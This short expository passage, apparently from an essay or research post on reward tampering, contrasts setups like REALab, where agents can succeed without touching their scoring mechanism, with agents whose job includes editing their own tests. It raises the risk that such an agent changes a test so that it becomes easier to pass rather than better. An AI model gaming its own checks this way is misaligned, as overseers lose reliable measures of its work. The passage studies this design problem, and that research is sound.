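A fixed line is practical when the agent can do its job without crossing it. Atinafu and Cohen's agents could improve their models without touching the scoring script, just as REALab's agents could collect every apple without touching a block. Kumar and colleagues list this separation as a limitation of REALab and suggest tasks in which the agent has to move the blocks to do its work. An agent whose job includes improving its own tests already has to cross that line. If its designers lock the tests, it can't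 fix a bad one, and if they don't, someone has to judge whether each change made the test better or only easier to pass.
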